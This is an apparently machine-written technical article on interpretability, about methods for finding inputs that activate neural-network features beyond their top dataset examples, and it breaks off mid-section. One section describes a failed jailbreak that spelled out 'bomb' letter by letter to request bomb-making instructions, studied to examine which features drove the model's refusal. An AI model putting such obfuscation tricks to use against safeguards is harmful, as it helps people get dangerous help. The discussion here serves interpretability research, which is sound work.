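# Methods for finding inputs that activate a learned feature beyond its top examples

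## Features, their top examples and what those examples miss

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output. Some of these numbers track recognisable things in the input. For example, one goes up when a picture shows fur, and another when a text is in Arabic script. Researchers who study the insides of networks call such a number a feature, and much of their work is finding out what each feature responds to. They usually run the network on a large collection of inputs, pick the few that give the feature its highest values, and look for what those inputs have in common.

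The resulting description is limited by the collection, which may not contain the input that would activate the feature most. Several methods try to get around this by using the network's weights and derivatives to construct inputs, then running the network on each one to check whether the feature activates.

### Neurons, tokens and latents

The simplest feature is a single neuron. It multiplies each number from an earlier layer by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. GPT-2, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* came with machine-written explanations for all of them.

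A language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, or less than a single character. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study at the AI company Anthropic of a very small language model, mentions an Arabic letter that is split into two tokens. A feature has a separate activation at each token, and a text's activation usually means the highest of these.

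The gradient of an activation gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the activation would change if that number increased slightly. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, describes how to start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient in small steps until the image strongly activates a chosen neuron. Text does not allow quite the same procedure, because one token cannot be changed into another in small steps.

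Neurons are awkward to study because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. One hypothesis is that the network represents more distinct things than it has neurons, so it represents each with its own weighted combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in the network's internal state, and it can serve as a feature just as a neuron can.

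A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network meant to find these directions. It learns to rewrite the model's internal state at one layer as a sum of a few parts, called latents, drawn from a large stock. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild the state accurately while using few latents at a time. In the run they examined most closely, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

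The latents' activations on an input x are

f(x) = σ(W_enc h(x) + b_enc)

where h(x) is the model's internal state, W_enc is a matrix of learned weights with one row per latent, b_enc holds one constant per latent, and σ is the activation function. Papers often write x for the internal state itself, which gives the shorter σ(W_enc x + b_enc). Some also subtract a further constant from the state first, but b_enc can absorb that.

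When σ is a ReLU, the constant works as a threshold. For example, if a latent has the row (1, 0.5) and a constant of −1, the state (2, −1) gives a weighted sum of 1.5. Adding the constant brings it down to 0.5, so the latent is on. The state (1, −1) gives a total of −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the latent is off. A match too weak to pass the threshold therefore produces zero output and zero gradient, because the ReLU is flat at zero for negative inputs.

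Gao and colleagues use a different rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. The cutoff therefore varies from token to token, and a latent that matches the text is still set to zero if k others are larger. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines what happens near this cutoff. It treats a latent as a candidate unit of analysis without assuming that it represents a concept, which is a sensible approach to all the features discussed here.

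### Searching a dataset

In dataset search, a researcher cuts a corpus into excerpts, runs the model on each, and records the activation of every feature at every token. For each feature, a program then ranks the excerpts by the feature's highest activation in each and keeps the top few. A person or, increasingly, another language model reads these top examples, perhaps ten or twenty short passages with the activating tokens highlighted, and writes a description of the feature.

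Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, kept the 64 excerpts that most strongly activated a neuron out of 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The procedure also works outside text. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) characterises latents of an image model by the concepts that recur among their most activating images. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, searched about 160,000 music clips, most of them about ten seconds long. Because a music token lasts around 20 milliseconds, too short for a listener to interpret, they averaged each feature's activation over the whole clip and took the ten clips with the highest averages.

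Dataset search is attractive because it takes little compute per feature when many features are studied. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that one can record every neuron in a network simultaneously, so a single pass over the corpus serves all features. With thousands of features, each one's share of the compute is tiny. Constructing inputs, by contrast, requires a separate search for each feature. Thompson and colleagues report about 200 seconds on one graphics card for a single search on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. At that rate, one search for each of 10,000 features would keep the card busy for 23 days. For a single feature, however, constructing inputs takes less compute than scanning half a billion tokens.

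Going through the examples takes longer than the C/N calculation suggests. Singh and colleagues calculated that listening to ten clips for each of about 655 active features from one SAE would take over 18 hours, not counting time to think about labels. This is partly why people use short lists of extreme examples.

### What a corpus leaves out

The corpus may not contain the input that activates a feature most strongly. Ordinary text can show that neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B responds to "i.e." and to "for example". Thompson and colleagues found by search that it responds even more strongly to "i.e. for example". They suspect that the neuron detects several phrases and that the combination triggers more than one of these detections. Hardly anyone has reason to write such text, so a larger corpus would probably not have helped much.

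Rare triggers are a milder case of the same problem. The neuron just described also reacts to the misspelling "exmaple". That string occurs in real text, but finding it would require scanning a great deal of text, and it would still have to activate the neuron more strongly than thousands of correctly spelled inputs to appear in a list of top examples. Rarity also affects whole latents. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead when it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and by that rule 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. Such a latent may be a failure of training, or it may respond to something missing from the sample, and its inactivity alone is not enough to determine which. Singh and colleagues discard any feature active in under 1% of their tracks because they consider so few examples insufficient for a reliable interpretation. This is reasonable, but it means the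 rarest features never get a description.

Another difficulty is that properties often occur together. *Feature Visualization* sets dataset images beside images made by gradient ascent for the same neurons. A neuron whose top examples show baseballs may be responding to stripes, and one that seems to detect clouds may need only fluffiness. If every baseball in the dataset has stitching and every stitched object is a baseball, top examples can't show which of the two a neuron responds to. The top images for one latent in *Beyond Interpretability* share a white throat and black eyes, and they can't show whether the throat alone would activate it. The latents themselves can have the same ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that when two features always occur together in the training data, an objective based on reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without extra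 assumptions.

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimized images separate what causes an activation from what accompanies it. In principle they can, because optimization need not add a baseball to the image if stripes alone activate the feature. It is less clear how much this helps people. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested this with an image network by asking participants to guess which of two covered patches would change a unit's activation more. They were right 67% of the time with optimized images, 66 to 67% with ordinary dataset samples, and 60% with no visual aid. A surer way to find out which of two properties activates a feature is to make an input that has one without the other and run the model on it.

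Top examples also leave out the inputs that activate a feature more weakly. In the "example" neuron of Pythia-12B, activations above 5 almost always come from example-related phrases, but Thompson and colleagues note that many other prompts push it up to 5. Someone who saw only the top examples would be wrong about much of what the neuron does. In a 2024 study of automatic feature descriptions, the research group EleutherAI compared descriptions written from the top examples with descriptions written from examples across all activation levels. The descriptions written from top examples were too narrow, and a language model using them was worse at predicting which other texts would activate the feature.

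This last fault comes from listing only the top examples, since the corpus also contains plenty of moderately activating text that can be sampled. Dataset search has an advantage here over methods that construct inputs. Searching for ever higher activations moves further from the feature's everyday behaviour, and Thompson and colleagues warn that their strongest prompts can mislead for this reason.

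### One neuron, three readings

The best-known demonstration of how much the choice of corpus matters is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran one unmodified copy of BERT, a 2018 language model, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages prepared for a question-answering task, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, BERT's final layer includes 768 numbers that serve as a summary of the whole sentence, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

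The sentences that most activated neuron 221 shared a clear pattern within each of three datasets, but the pattern was different in each, so the top examples from one dataset would have missed the other two patterns. In the Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they opened with a date and went on to describe a historical event, such as a stadium negotiation, an air battle or a band's new contract. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

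To find out how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set was either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of the 768 numbers) or, as a control, ten sentences drawn at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether it was a top ten or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the control sets. Yet each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

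A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of BERT's neurons, and there is no particular reason to think the model uses it to represent anything. Yet the top examples for random directions looked as meaningful as those for real neurons. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature encodes what the list shows, at least in this model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to geometry. A simple linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using the internal states, so each collection occupies its own region, and the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one region to the next. Neighbouring sentences within a region resemble each other, and the ten furthest sentences tend to be neighbours, so they share a topic whatever the direction may encode. Some of the patterns also depended on the annotator, as one reported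 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared datasets in pairs, looking at the ten top examples from each. The activation ranges of the two sets of examples overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other cases, merging the datasets would have produced a top ten drawn entirely from one of them, hiding the interpretation that the other suggested. They recommend searching several datasets and comparing the results.

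They still found some evidence of meaning in BERT's neurons. For some pairs of a neuron and a word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30% of pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. So a little meaning seems to carry over between datasets, but most of what looks like meaning in one dataset does not. They studied only one model, at the level of whole sentences, and looked at earlier layers only informally. Their work also predates the use of SAEs on language models, so one might hope that learned features, which are designed to be cleaner than neurons, would avoid this problem.

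### The bomb features

A 2025 case suggests that they can. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a collection of informal notes, analyzes a failed jailbreak, a prompt meant to trick a model into answering a dangerous request. The prompt spelled out "bomb" letter by letter and asked how to make one, and the model refused. The analysis traced which learned features led to the refusal and concluded that the model had reacted to the mention of a bomb, with no sign that it had registered the request to *make* one.

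Readers who looked up the features had grounds to object, because the published top examples for some of them seemed to be specifically about making bombs. The team had named the features from an internal dataset, but the published examples came from an open-source dataset that was too narrow. To show the difference, the researchers wrote prompts by hand and compared each activation with the highest among the published examples. For one feature, a username containing "bombay" reached 114.9% of that maximum, a question about "bomb" as a slang word reached 113.5%, and a request for a meme with the bomb emoji reached 111.6%. "How to make a bomb" reached 89.3%. The feature responds to "bomb" in almost any form, even when it appears by chance inside another word, and not specifically to bomb-making as the published examples suggested.

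A second feature responds to harmful requests, and its published maximum was harder to exceed. No short prompt matched that maximum, although a bare file name suggesting bomb instructions activated the feature more strongly (88.5%) than asking directly how to make a bomb (78.8%). The researchers exceeded the maximum only by combining elements of several examples into one longer prompt, which reached 110.3%.

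Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and two features are too few to show how often top examples mislead. Still, a handful of handwritten prompts was enough to overturn a reading that had looked obvious from the top examples. Handwritten prompts test only what the writer thinks to try, so Anthropic also recommends automatic methods. It names fluent dreaming, a search procedure by Thompson and colleagues that changes a text step by step to raise a feature's activation while keeping the text readable.

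### Selectivity, sensitivity and the search problem

Selectivity is the share of a feature's activating inputs, within a stated activation range and dataset, that fit one description. A feature highly selective for Arabic script rarely activates on anything else. Sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. A feature selective for Arabic script may still have low sensitivity if it is inactive on much Arabic text.

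Bricken and colleagues call selectivity "specificity". Work on automatic descriptions often grades the description as a predictor of the feature, so the description's recall corresponds to the feature's selectivity and its precision to the feature's sensitivity. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". If we describe it as the "stop" feature, selectivity is perfect because every activating text contains "stop", but sensitivity is poor because most texts containing "stop" don't activate the feature. If we describe it as the "don't stop" feature, sensitivity improves, but selectivity falls because the feature also activates on "can't stop".

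Top examples give evidence about a feature's selectivity only at its highest activations, and only in the corpus searched. They give no evidence about its sensitivity, because they are all chosen for activating the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) make this point in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, and test features on newly generated texts that resemble the activating ones.

Let D be the corpus and m the feature's highest activation on it. To find an unexpected trigger, we need an input x outside D for which the activation f(x) is close to m or above it. Trying every input is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^56 different texts of 12 tokens, the length that Thompson and colleagues used. But running the model on any single x is quick and gives f(x) directly, so the difficulty is choosing which x to try.

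## Checking a candidate input against the raw activation

Search methods use estimates to pick inputs that are likely to activate the feature. These estimates are often wrong, so there is little reason to trust a candidate before running it through the model.

Many searches use gradients to predict how swapping one token for another will change the activation, but gradients are most reliable for small changes, and a token swap is not small. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) tested these predictions on 50 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They ranked possible replacement tokens by gradient, tried some of the top 1,024, and recorded which swaps raised the activation. The successful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, so a token's rank was a poor guide to whether it would raise the activation at all, although the largest gains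 clustered near the top.

A latent's published description can also mislead. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the descriptions and top examples of various latents and asked it to write strongly activating texts. One latent responds mostly to the number "1", but its description suggested something else, and GPT-4o's texts missed the trigger. A gradient-based search that did not use the description found texts with high activations.

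### From text to activation

The check starts with the tokens, because a search can produce a sequence that no typed text would give. For example, it may put "ex" next to "ample", while the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) turns the printed word "example" into a single token. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) states the requirement as

tok(dec(a)) = a

where a is the token sequence, dec turns it into text and tok turns text back into tokens. That work searches only among sequences that meet the condition. One can also test for it afterwards and, if the tokens have changed, read the feature on the new ones, since those are what the model receives when somebody types the text.

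Even text sampled from a language model sometimes fails this test. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) sampled 2,048 completions in each of several settings. Affected completions differed in 2.6 tokens on average, and at most 0.08% of all sampled tokens differed. Nothing in particular steers a gradient search toward the usual way of dividing words, so its candidates probably fail more often. In a candidate of 12 tokens, two or three changed tokens could include the whole trigger.

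The next step is to run the unmodified model. If the feature is an SAE latent, the SAE should only read the internal state, without feeding its imperfect reconstruction back into the model. The candidate should also have the same surrounding context as the dataset excerpts. Many models are meant to be run with a special start token before every text, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that a model trained with this token always in first place performs much worse without it. An activation measured in such a model without the token is hard to compare with other activations.

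The researcher must also decide which token's activation to report. Cardoso and colleagues read the last token. Graham and colleagues use the highest value anywhere in the text for their main comparison, and they also consider the mean. The choice matters a lot for a latent that responds to single words. If it reaches 40 on one token of a 20-token text and is zero on the rest, the maximum is 40, the mean is 2, and the last-token reading is zero unless the trigger comes last. A mean suits a feature that stays active through a whole passage, such as one for French. But the dataset figure used for comparison must then also be a mean, and most published top examples come with maxima.

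The last step before the comparison is to apply the rest of the latent's formula. Some search programs maximise the dot product, which is the weighted sum without the latent's constant, or bias. This is convenient because the dot product has a gradient even when the latent is off, but it is not the activation. In a JumpReLU SAE, a common type, the activation is the dot product plus the bias if that total exceeds the latent's own threshold, and zero otherwise. In a TopK SAE, finding the cutoff requires computing every latent at that token.

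In this invented example, a latent has a bias of −12, a threshold of 5, and four top examples with raw activations of 40, 38, 35 and 33. A search returns a candidate with a dot product of 46. Adding the bias gives 34, which is above the threshold, so the candidate's raw activation is 34, lower than three of the four top examples. The candidate's 46 is not comparable to the strongest example's 40 because the 40 already includes the bias. The strongest example's dot product is 52.

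### Ratio, rank and z-score

The activation ratio is the candidate's raw activation divided by the strongest dataset example's, or f(x)/m in the earlier notation. For the invented candidate, it is 34/40, or 0.85. The percentages for the bomb features were also activation ratios. Ratios let us compare latents with very different scales, which is useful because Cardoso and colleagues found that latents in later layers typically have much higher maxima.

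However, the ratio depends heavily on a single text, the corpus's top example. If the corpus had lacked its top three examples, the same candidate would have scored 34/33, or 1.03, and counted as a discovery. If the corpus had contained one outlier at 80, the ratio would have been 0.43. A ratio above 1 therefore means only that the candidate activates the feature more than any text in the corpus searched, which is easy to achieve when the corpus is small.

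A candidate's activation rank is the place it would take in the list of top examples. The invented candidate has rank 4, behind 40, 38 and 35. Cardoso and colleagues use the top 15 examples after removing duplicates, so a candidate weaker than all of them gets rank 16. If duplicates were kept, one passage copied across many web pages could fill the list. One unusually strong example shifts the rank by only one place, but the rank doesn't show how large the differences in activation are. In the invented list, candidates at 40.1 and 80 would both rank first, and candidates at 32 and zero would both rank last.

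Neither measure tells us how unusual the activation is compared with ordinary text. For that one can run random prompts and compute a z-score:

z = (f(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the feature's mean activation on the random prompts and σ is the standard deviation. If the invented latent has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, the candidate's z-score is 11. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, used this kind of score for each feature's strongest activation over 100,000 prompts, and combined it with how often the feature was among the most active to choose 256 features out of 49,152 for display.

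The z-score is less informative for SAE latents than it looks, because most latents are off on nearly all text. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 on one random prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest. The standard deviation is then about 0.16, so a candidate that reaches 5 gets a z-score of about 32, even though one random prompt in a thousand activates the latent just as strongly. The number of random prompts that match or exceed the candidate's activation is easier to interpret.

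The random prompts also have to match the candidate roughly in length and in the position where the feature is read. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, applies the same formula to neurons in a model of computer code, and measures the mean and spread separately for different kinds of position. For example, a neuron's usual activation on the function name "len" differs between the first line of a short program and twenty lines into a longer one, so pooling the two would give the wrong scale for both. Wilam also sets a minimum value for the spread, because dividing by a very small number inflates the score, and checks how much this minimum affects the results.

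Another problem is that the search picks its best result from many attempts. The simplest method in the comparison by Cardoso and colleagues generates 32 candidates in each of 50 rounds, so at least 1,600 in total. The best of 1,600 random prompts would also have a much higher activation than the average random prompt. A fair baseline is therefore the best result from a random search with the same number of candidates.

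### Controlled edits

A high raw activation shows that a text activates the feature, but not which part of the text is responsible. To find out, one can replace the suspected trigger, leave the rest unchanged, and run the model again. Suppose the invented candidate contains "harbour", and replacing it with "kitchen" lowers the dot product from 46 to 15. The bias reduces this to 3, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 34 to zero. The activation evidently depended on "harbour", or at least on something that "kitchen" lacks. Putting "harbour" into unrelated sentences would show whether the word alone is enough to activate the feature.

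Replacing a word is usually better than deleting it, since a deletion moves all the later tokens. Cutting the text down to the trigger is even riskier. Tian and colleagues shortened activating texts to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and many latents failed to activate on their own shortened examples. They kept only latents that had enough examples before this test and were active on at least 90% of the shortened ones. Together, these two requirements excluded 51% of the latents in SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 79% in SAEs with about a million.

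Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2025, another set of informal notes, describes a good series of controlled edits. Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar tested whether a latent in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to prose about eyes in several languages would also respond to text-based drawings of eyes. They used Claude to generate smiley faces in ASCII art, which draws with keyboard characters, and in SVG, a code that lists shapes with their positions and colours. They removed every comment or label that might reveal what the drawing showed. The latent was active on the eyes in both kinds of drawing.

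They then varied the context. In the ASCII face, a single underscore, a forehead made of slashes and two @ signs were enough to activate the latent on the eyes, while an @ sign alone did not activate it. In the SVG face, the eyes needed only a preceding circle for the head. But when they kept the full face and moved the eyes above it, the activation disappeared. Claude processes text from beginning to end, so the activation at a token can depend only on that token and what comes before it, and the face now came after the eyes.

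These edits rule out the idea that the latent simply responds to @ signs or small circles, but they do not establish that it requires a face, since some other drawing might also activate it. Anthropic's tests on an SVG dog, using features from a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggest that the requirement is fairly loose. When the researchers rearranged the four lines of code for the dog's eyes, activation fell only on the circle they had moved above the torso. The ears and nose also activated the eye feature somewhat. Changing the colour or radius made little difference here, although the latent in Haiku 3.5 had been sensitive to the colour of the circles, so results from one model or drawing may not hold for another.

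A feature for mouths was most active on one of the curves that form the same dog's mouth. After the researchers moved these curves away from the eyes, the feature was most active on the dog's red collar. They don't know whether this is because the collar looks like a mouth or because it is close to the eyes. Changing the collar's shape and position separately would help distinguish these explanations.

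A particularly useful edit is to keep the token and change its role. In a study of code, Wilam looks for neurons that respond to Python's "for" loop by comparing prompts that contain such a loop with prompts where "for" appears in a comment, a string or part of a name. A neuron that merely detects the word should respond about equally to both sets. Wilam draws the surrounding code from the same distribution for both sets and generates many prompts for each, because a single pair could differ by chance.

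Wilam checks that the difference is larger than chance by shuffling the labels of the two sets and recomputing it. Wilam does not interpret a real difference unless it exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled differences. The same check would make sense for candidate inputs, especially when an edit lowers the activation only slightly.

### Testing a description with generated inputs

If a description is right, new inputs that fit it should activate the feature. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for neurons in image classifiers in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They kept a neuron only if the 99th percentile of its activations over a dataset was more than ten times the median, which excluded neurons that respond about equally to everything. For each remaining neuron, they cropped the 20 most activating images to the most active region and grouped similar crops, in case the neuron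 responded to more than one concept. They then used CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase fits a picture, to choose the two best phrases for each group from a fixed list.

An image generator produces several new pictures from each phrase, and the classifier runs on them. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that exceed a threshold reached by only the top 1% of dataset images. One neuron in the classifier ResNet-18 had two candidate descriptions, both based on its most activating images. "Curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" had 0.26, so Ji and colleagues suspect that the second is incorrect. I think it may be incomplete rather than incorrect, since only 1% of dataset images pass the threshold.

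For the classifier ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. Part of this gap arises because Ji and colleagues discard descriptions that score below the initial mean and then average the rest, which raises the figure regardless of the descriptions' quality. Without the verification step, the average was 73%. This is a fairer comparison with 58%, though it still leaves out the neurons that failed the initial selection.

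The test also depends on the image generator. The average rate was 75% for a classifier trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes, and the generated pictures did not look much like real aerial views. When a picture fails to activate a neuron, the description may be wrong, or the picture may be a poor example of what it describes.

To deal with this problem for text, Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 activating examples of a latent, without any description, and had it write ten similar texts. Human raters then judged a mix of real activating examples, texts written for other latents, and some of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, without knowing which were which. They called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, so most of the failures were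 due to the latents rather than the generated texts.

Tests of this kind measure sensitivity but not selectivity. A neuron that responded equally well to curly coats and school buses could still score 0.98 for "curly dense coat". Discovering the response to school buses requires a search or a broad sample of other inputs.

### False positives

Some candidates have a high raw activation for reasons largely unrelated to their content. The best-documented cause is the first position in the text. In nearly all the language models that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) examined, the internal state at that position contains a few enormous values, whichever token comes first. The explanation involves attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Nothing precedes the first token, so attention reduces to the same fixed calculation there in every text.

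The start token has an effect separate from that of being first. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped it with the token in position 16. Other tokens still attended unusually strongly to the start token in its new position, and also to the token that replaced it.

SAEs learn latents that reflect these effects. Gao and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small whose large values, usually between 14.6 and 14.8, always occur at the first token. If a researcher tests candidates for such a latent without a start token, almost any text will look like a success. Researchers usually avoid this by ignoring the first position in both the candidate and the dataset. It also helps to put a neutral sentence before the candidate and check whether the latent still activates.

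Ignoring the first position is not always enough. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variation in a model's internal states lies along a single direction. Excluding the first position reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For affected models, they recommend removing that direction from the internal states before training the SAE, so the researcher needs a new SAE as well as a better check.

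Punctuation can cause a similar problem, since full stops and line breaks sometimes produce the same enormous values as the first token. Changing the punctuation while keeping the supposed trigger tests for this. Length can also raise the activation. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a latent in GPT-2 small that becomes more active later in a text, so a long candidate would activate it more than short random prompts would, whatever the candidate was about. Comparing the candidate with random prompts of the same length would reveal this.

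Gibberish candidates are the hardest case. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that optimized prompts tend to contain rare tokens, and that a simple classifier can distinguish them from natural prompts using the model's internal state. The activation is real, but it may depend on a combination that ordinary text never produces. Graham and colleagues reduce this risk by accepting only candidates with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing. Text below that range often just repeats a word. A more direct remedy is to write a normal sentence containing the suspected trigger and run the model on it.

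## Attribution from tokens and weights to candidate inputs

Attribution estimates how much each token, or each part of the network, contributed to a feature's activation. To look for new inputs that activate the feature, we can start with a text that already does, keep the tokens that matter, change the rest, and run the model on the result. Some attribution methods use only the network's weights, so they can produce candidates even for a feature that nothing in the corpus activates.

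### Gradients and removal

The most direct way to find out what a token contributes is to remove it and run the model again. This is leave-one-out removal, and it gives token i the score

L_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Gradient times input estimates the same quantity from derivatives:

G_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Here x_i is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model, and the dot is a dot product. If f were linear in the embedding, G_i would be exactly the drop in activation from setting the embedding to zero. The estimate needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network to get the gradient for every token, whereas removing each token of a 1,000-token text in turn takes 1,000 runs.

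The two scores can disagree even for a very simple feature, such as

f = ReLU(2a + 3b − 4)

where a is 1 if one word is present and 0 if it is absent, and b does the same for another word. With both words present, the sum is 1, so f is 1. The gradient is 2 for a and 3 for b, and gradient times input therefore predicts that removing a would lower f by 2. But f can fall only by 1, because the ReLU stops it at zero. Removing b also lowers it by 1. Leave-one-out removal correctly shows that the feature needs both words, whereas the gradient makes b look more important.

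If only b is present, the sum is −1 and f is zero. Adding a would turn the feature on, but the ReLU is flat here, so the gradient is zero for both words and can't guide a search. The search can instead start from a text that already activates the feature, or use the gradient of the sum before the ReLU, which is still 2 for a.

A compromise is to average the gradient over several points between zero and the actual value. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this with ten points in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to estimate how the output of Pythia-70M, a small language model, would change if they set one of its SAE latents to zero. The same method works for a feature's activation. In the example with both words present, we take the gradient for *a* at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. It is 2 at the four points above 0.5 and zero at the others, so the average is 0.8, close to the true fall of 1.

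Marks and colleagues found that the single-gradient estimate was accurate for most latents but too low in the earliest parts of the network, where averaging helped considerably. This is a reason to be cautious with token scores, since embeddings come before all the layers.

Removing tokens can also mislead. If a text contains the relevant word twice, removing either copy alone may leave the activation unchanged, so both copies score zero even though the feature depends on the word. Removing both at once would reveal the dependence. The replacement token also matters, because a blank or padding token is itself an unusual input.

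### Neuron to Graph

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses leave-one-out removal in an automatic method for finding related inputs. The paper applies the method to a six-layer language model with 3,072 neurons per layer, starting from each neuron's top 20 examples on a public website. Each example is 1,024 tokens long, and most of that text is usually irrelevant to the neuron.

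The program first finds the token with the highest activation in the example, called the pivot. It starts with the pivot alone and adds the preceding tokens one at a time, running the model at each step, until the activation at the pivot is at least half its value in the full text. It then discards any earlier tokens and all tokens after the pivot.

Next, the program replaces each remaining token with a padding token and computes

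importance = 1 − f(text with the padding token) / f(text)

with f read at the pivot. For example, suppose a neuron is active on the last word of "boats left the harbour". If padding out "boats" lowers the activation from 10 to 2, the importance of "boats" is 0.8.

The program uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to generate other words that fit in place of each important token before the pivot. It then runs the model being studied on every new text and keeps those in which the activation at the pivot is more than half that of the shortened text. In the example, it would keep "ships left the harbour" at 9 and discard "trains left the harbour" at 1. It treats the unimportant tokens as wildcards that any token can match, although it has tested them only by replacing them with the padding token.

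This is a generous standard for a new input. A shortened text can have half the activation of the full one, and a substituted text can have half of that, so the program may keep a text with only a quarter of the original activation. That is reasonable for mapping a neuron's range, but many of these texts would activate the neuron much less than its top examples do.

Finally, the program merges the texts into a graph of token patterns, each with the activation it produced. One neuron in the fifth layer responds to text that begins with "category: reptiles" and later contains "idae", as in the scientific name of the gecko family. The distance between the two varies, and the graph records both without the text between them. Another neuron has three separate patterns, from phrases in Dutch, English and Swedish. Polysemantic neurons often appear as separate patterns like these.

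The graph can also predict where a neuron will be active in new text. Foote and colleagues built each graph from ten of the neuron's top examples and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as active at a token if its activation exceeded half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall is the share of real activations that the graph predicted. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. They compared the graphs with two lookup tables, one that ignores context and one that requires an exact match with the five preceding tokens.

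| Method | Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | First | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Token lookup | First | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Token and five before it | First | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Neuron to Graph | Last | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Token lookup | Last | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Token and five before it | Last | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The graphs did best overall, but by the last layer most of their predicted activations were wrong. The behaviour of neurons in later layers is harder to capture from ten examples because these neurons tend to respond to broader ideas, which many different words can express, and need more context. The model had an activation function meant to make its neurons less polysemantic, so Foote and colleagues expect the method to do worse on more typical models.

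These figures measure how well the whole graph performs, not how much the substituted texts contributed. The test examples come from the same top 20 as the examples used to build the graph, so the test cannot show whether the method finds kinds of input that the dataset lacks. It probably finds few, because DistilBERT proposes words that would be natural in the original sentence. For example, DistilBERT would be unlikely to suggest "exmaple" for the Pythia-12B neuron that responds to that misspelling.

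Still, a graph can help a person find a rule that covers inputs beyond its own entries. Foote and colleagues searched the finished graphs for patterns in which the same token appears twice, and found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens as long as they are part of a repeated sequence. A graph of exact tokens cannot express this rule, but once a person has noticed it, any new repeated sequence is a candidate input. The method also takes little compute: building graphs for all the neurons took about 48 hours on one modest graphics card, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

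### Ranking the vocabulary by weights

Candidates can also come straight from the weights. A language model keeps an internal state for each token, which begins as the token's embedding. Each layer then adds two things to it: the output of attention and the output of a block called the MLP, which contains the neurons and works on each token separately. Because the state is a running sum, its dot product with a feature's encoder direction w (the feature's row in the matrix W_enc) splits into parts:

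w · h = w · e + w · (attention outputs) + w · (MLP outputs)

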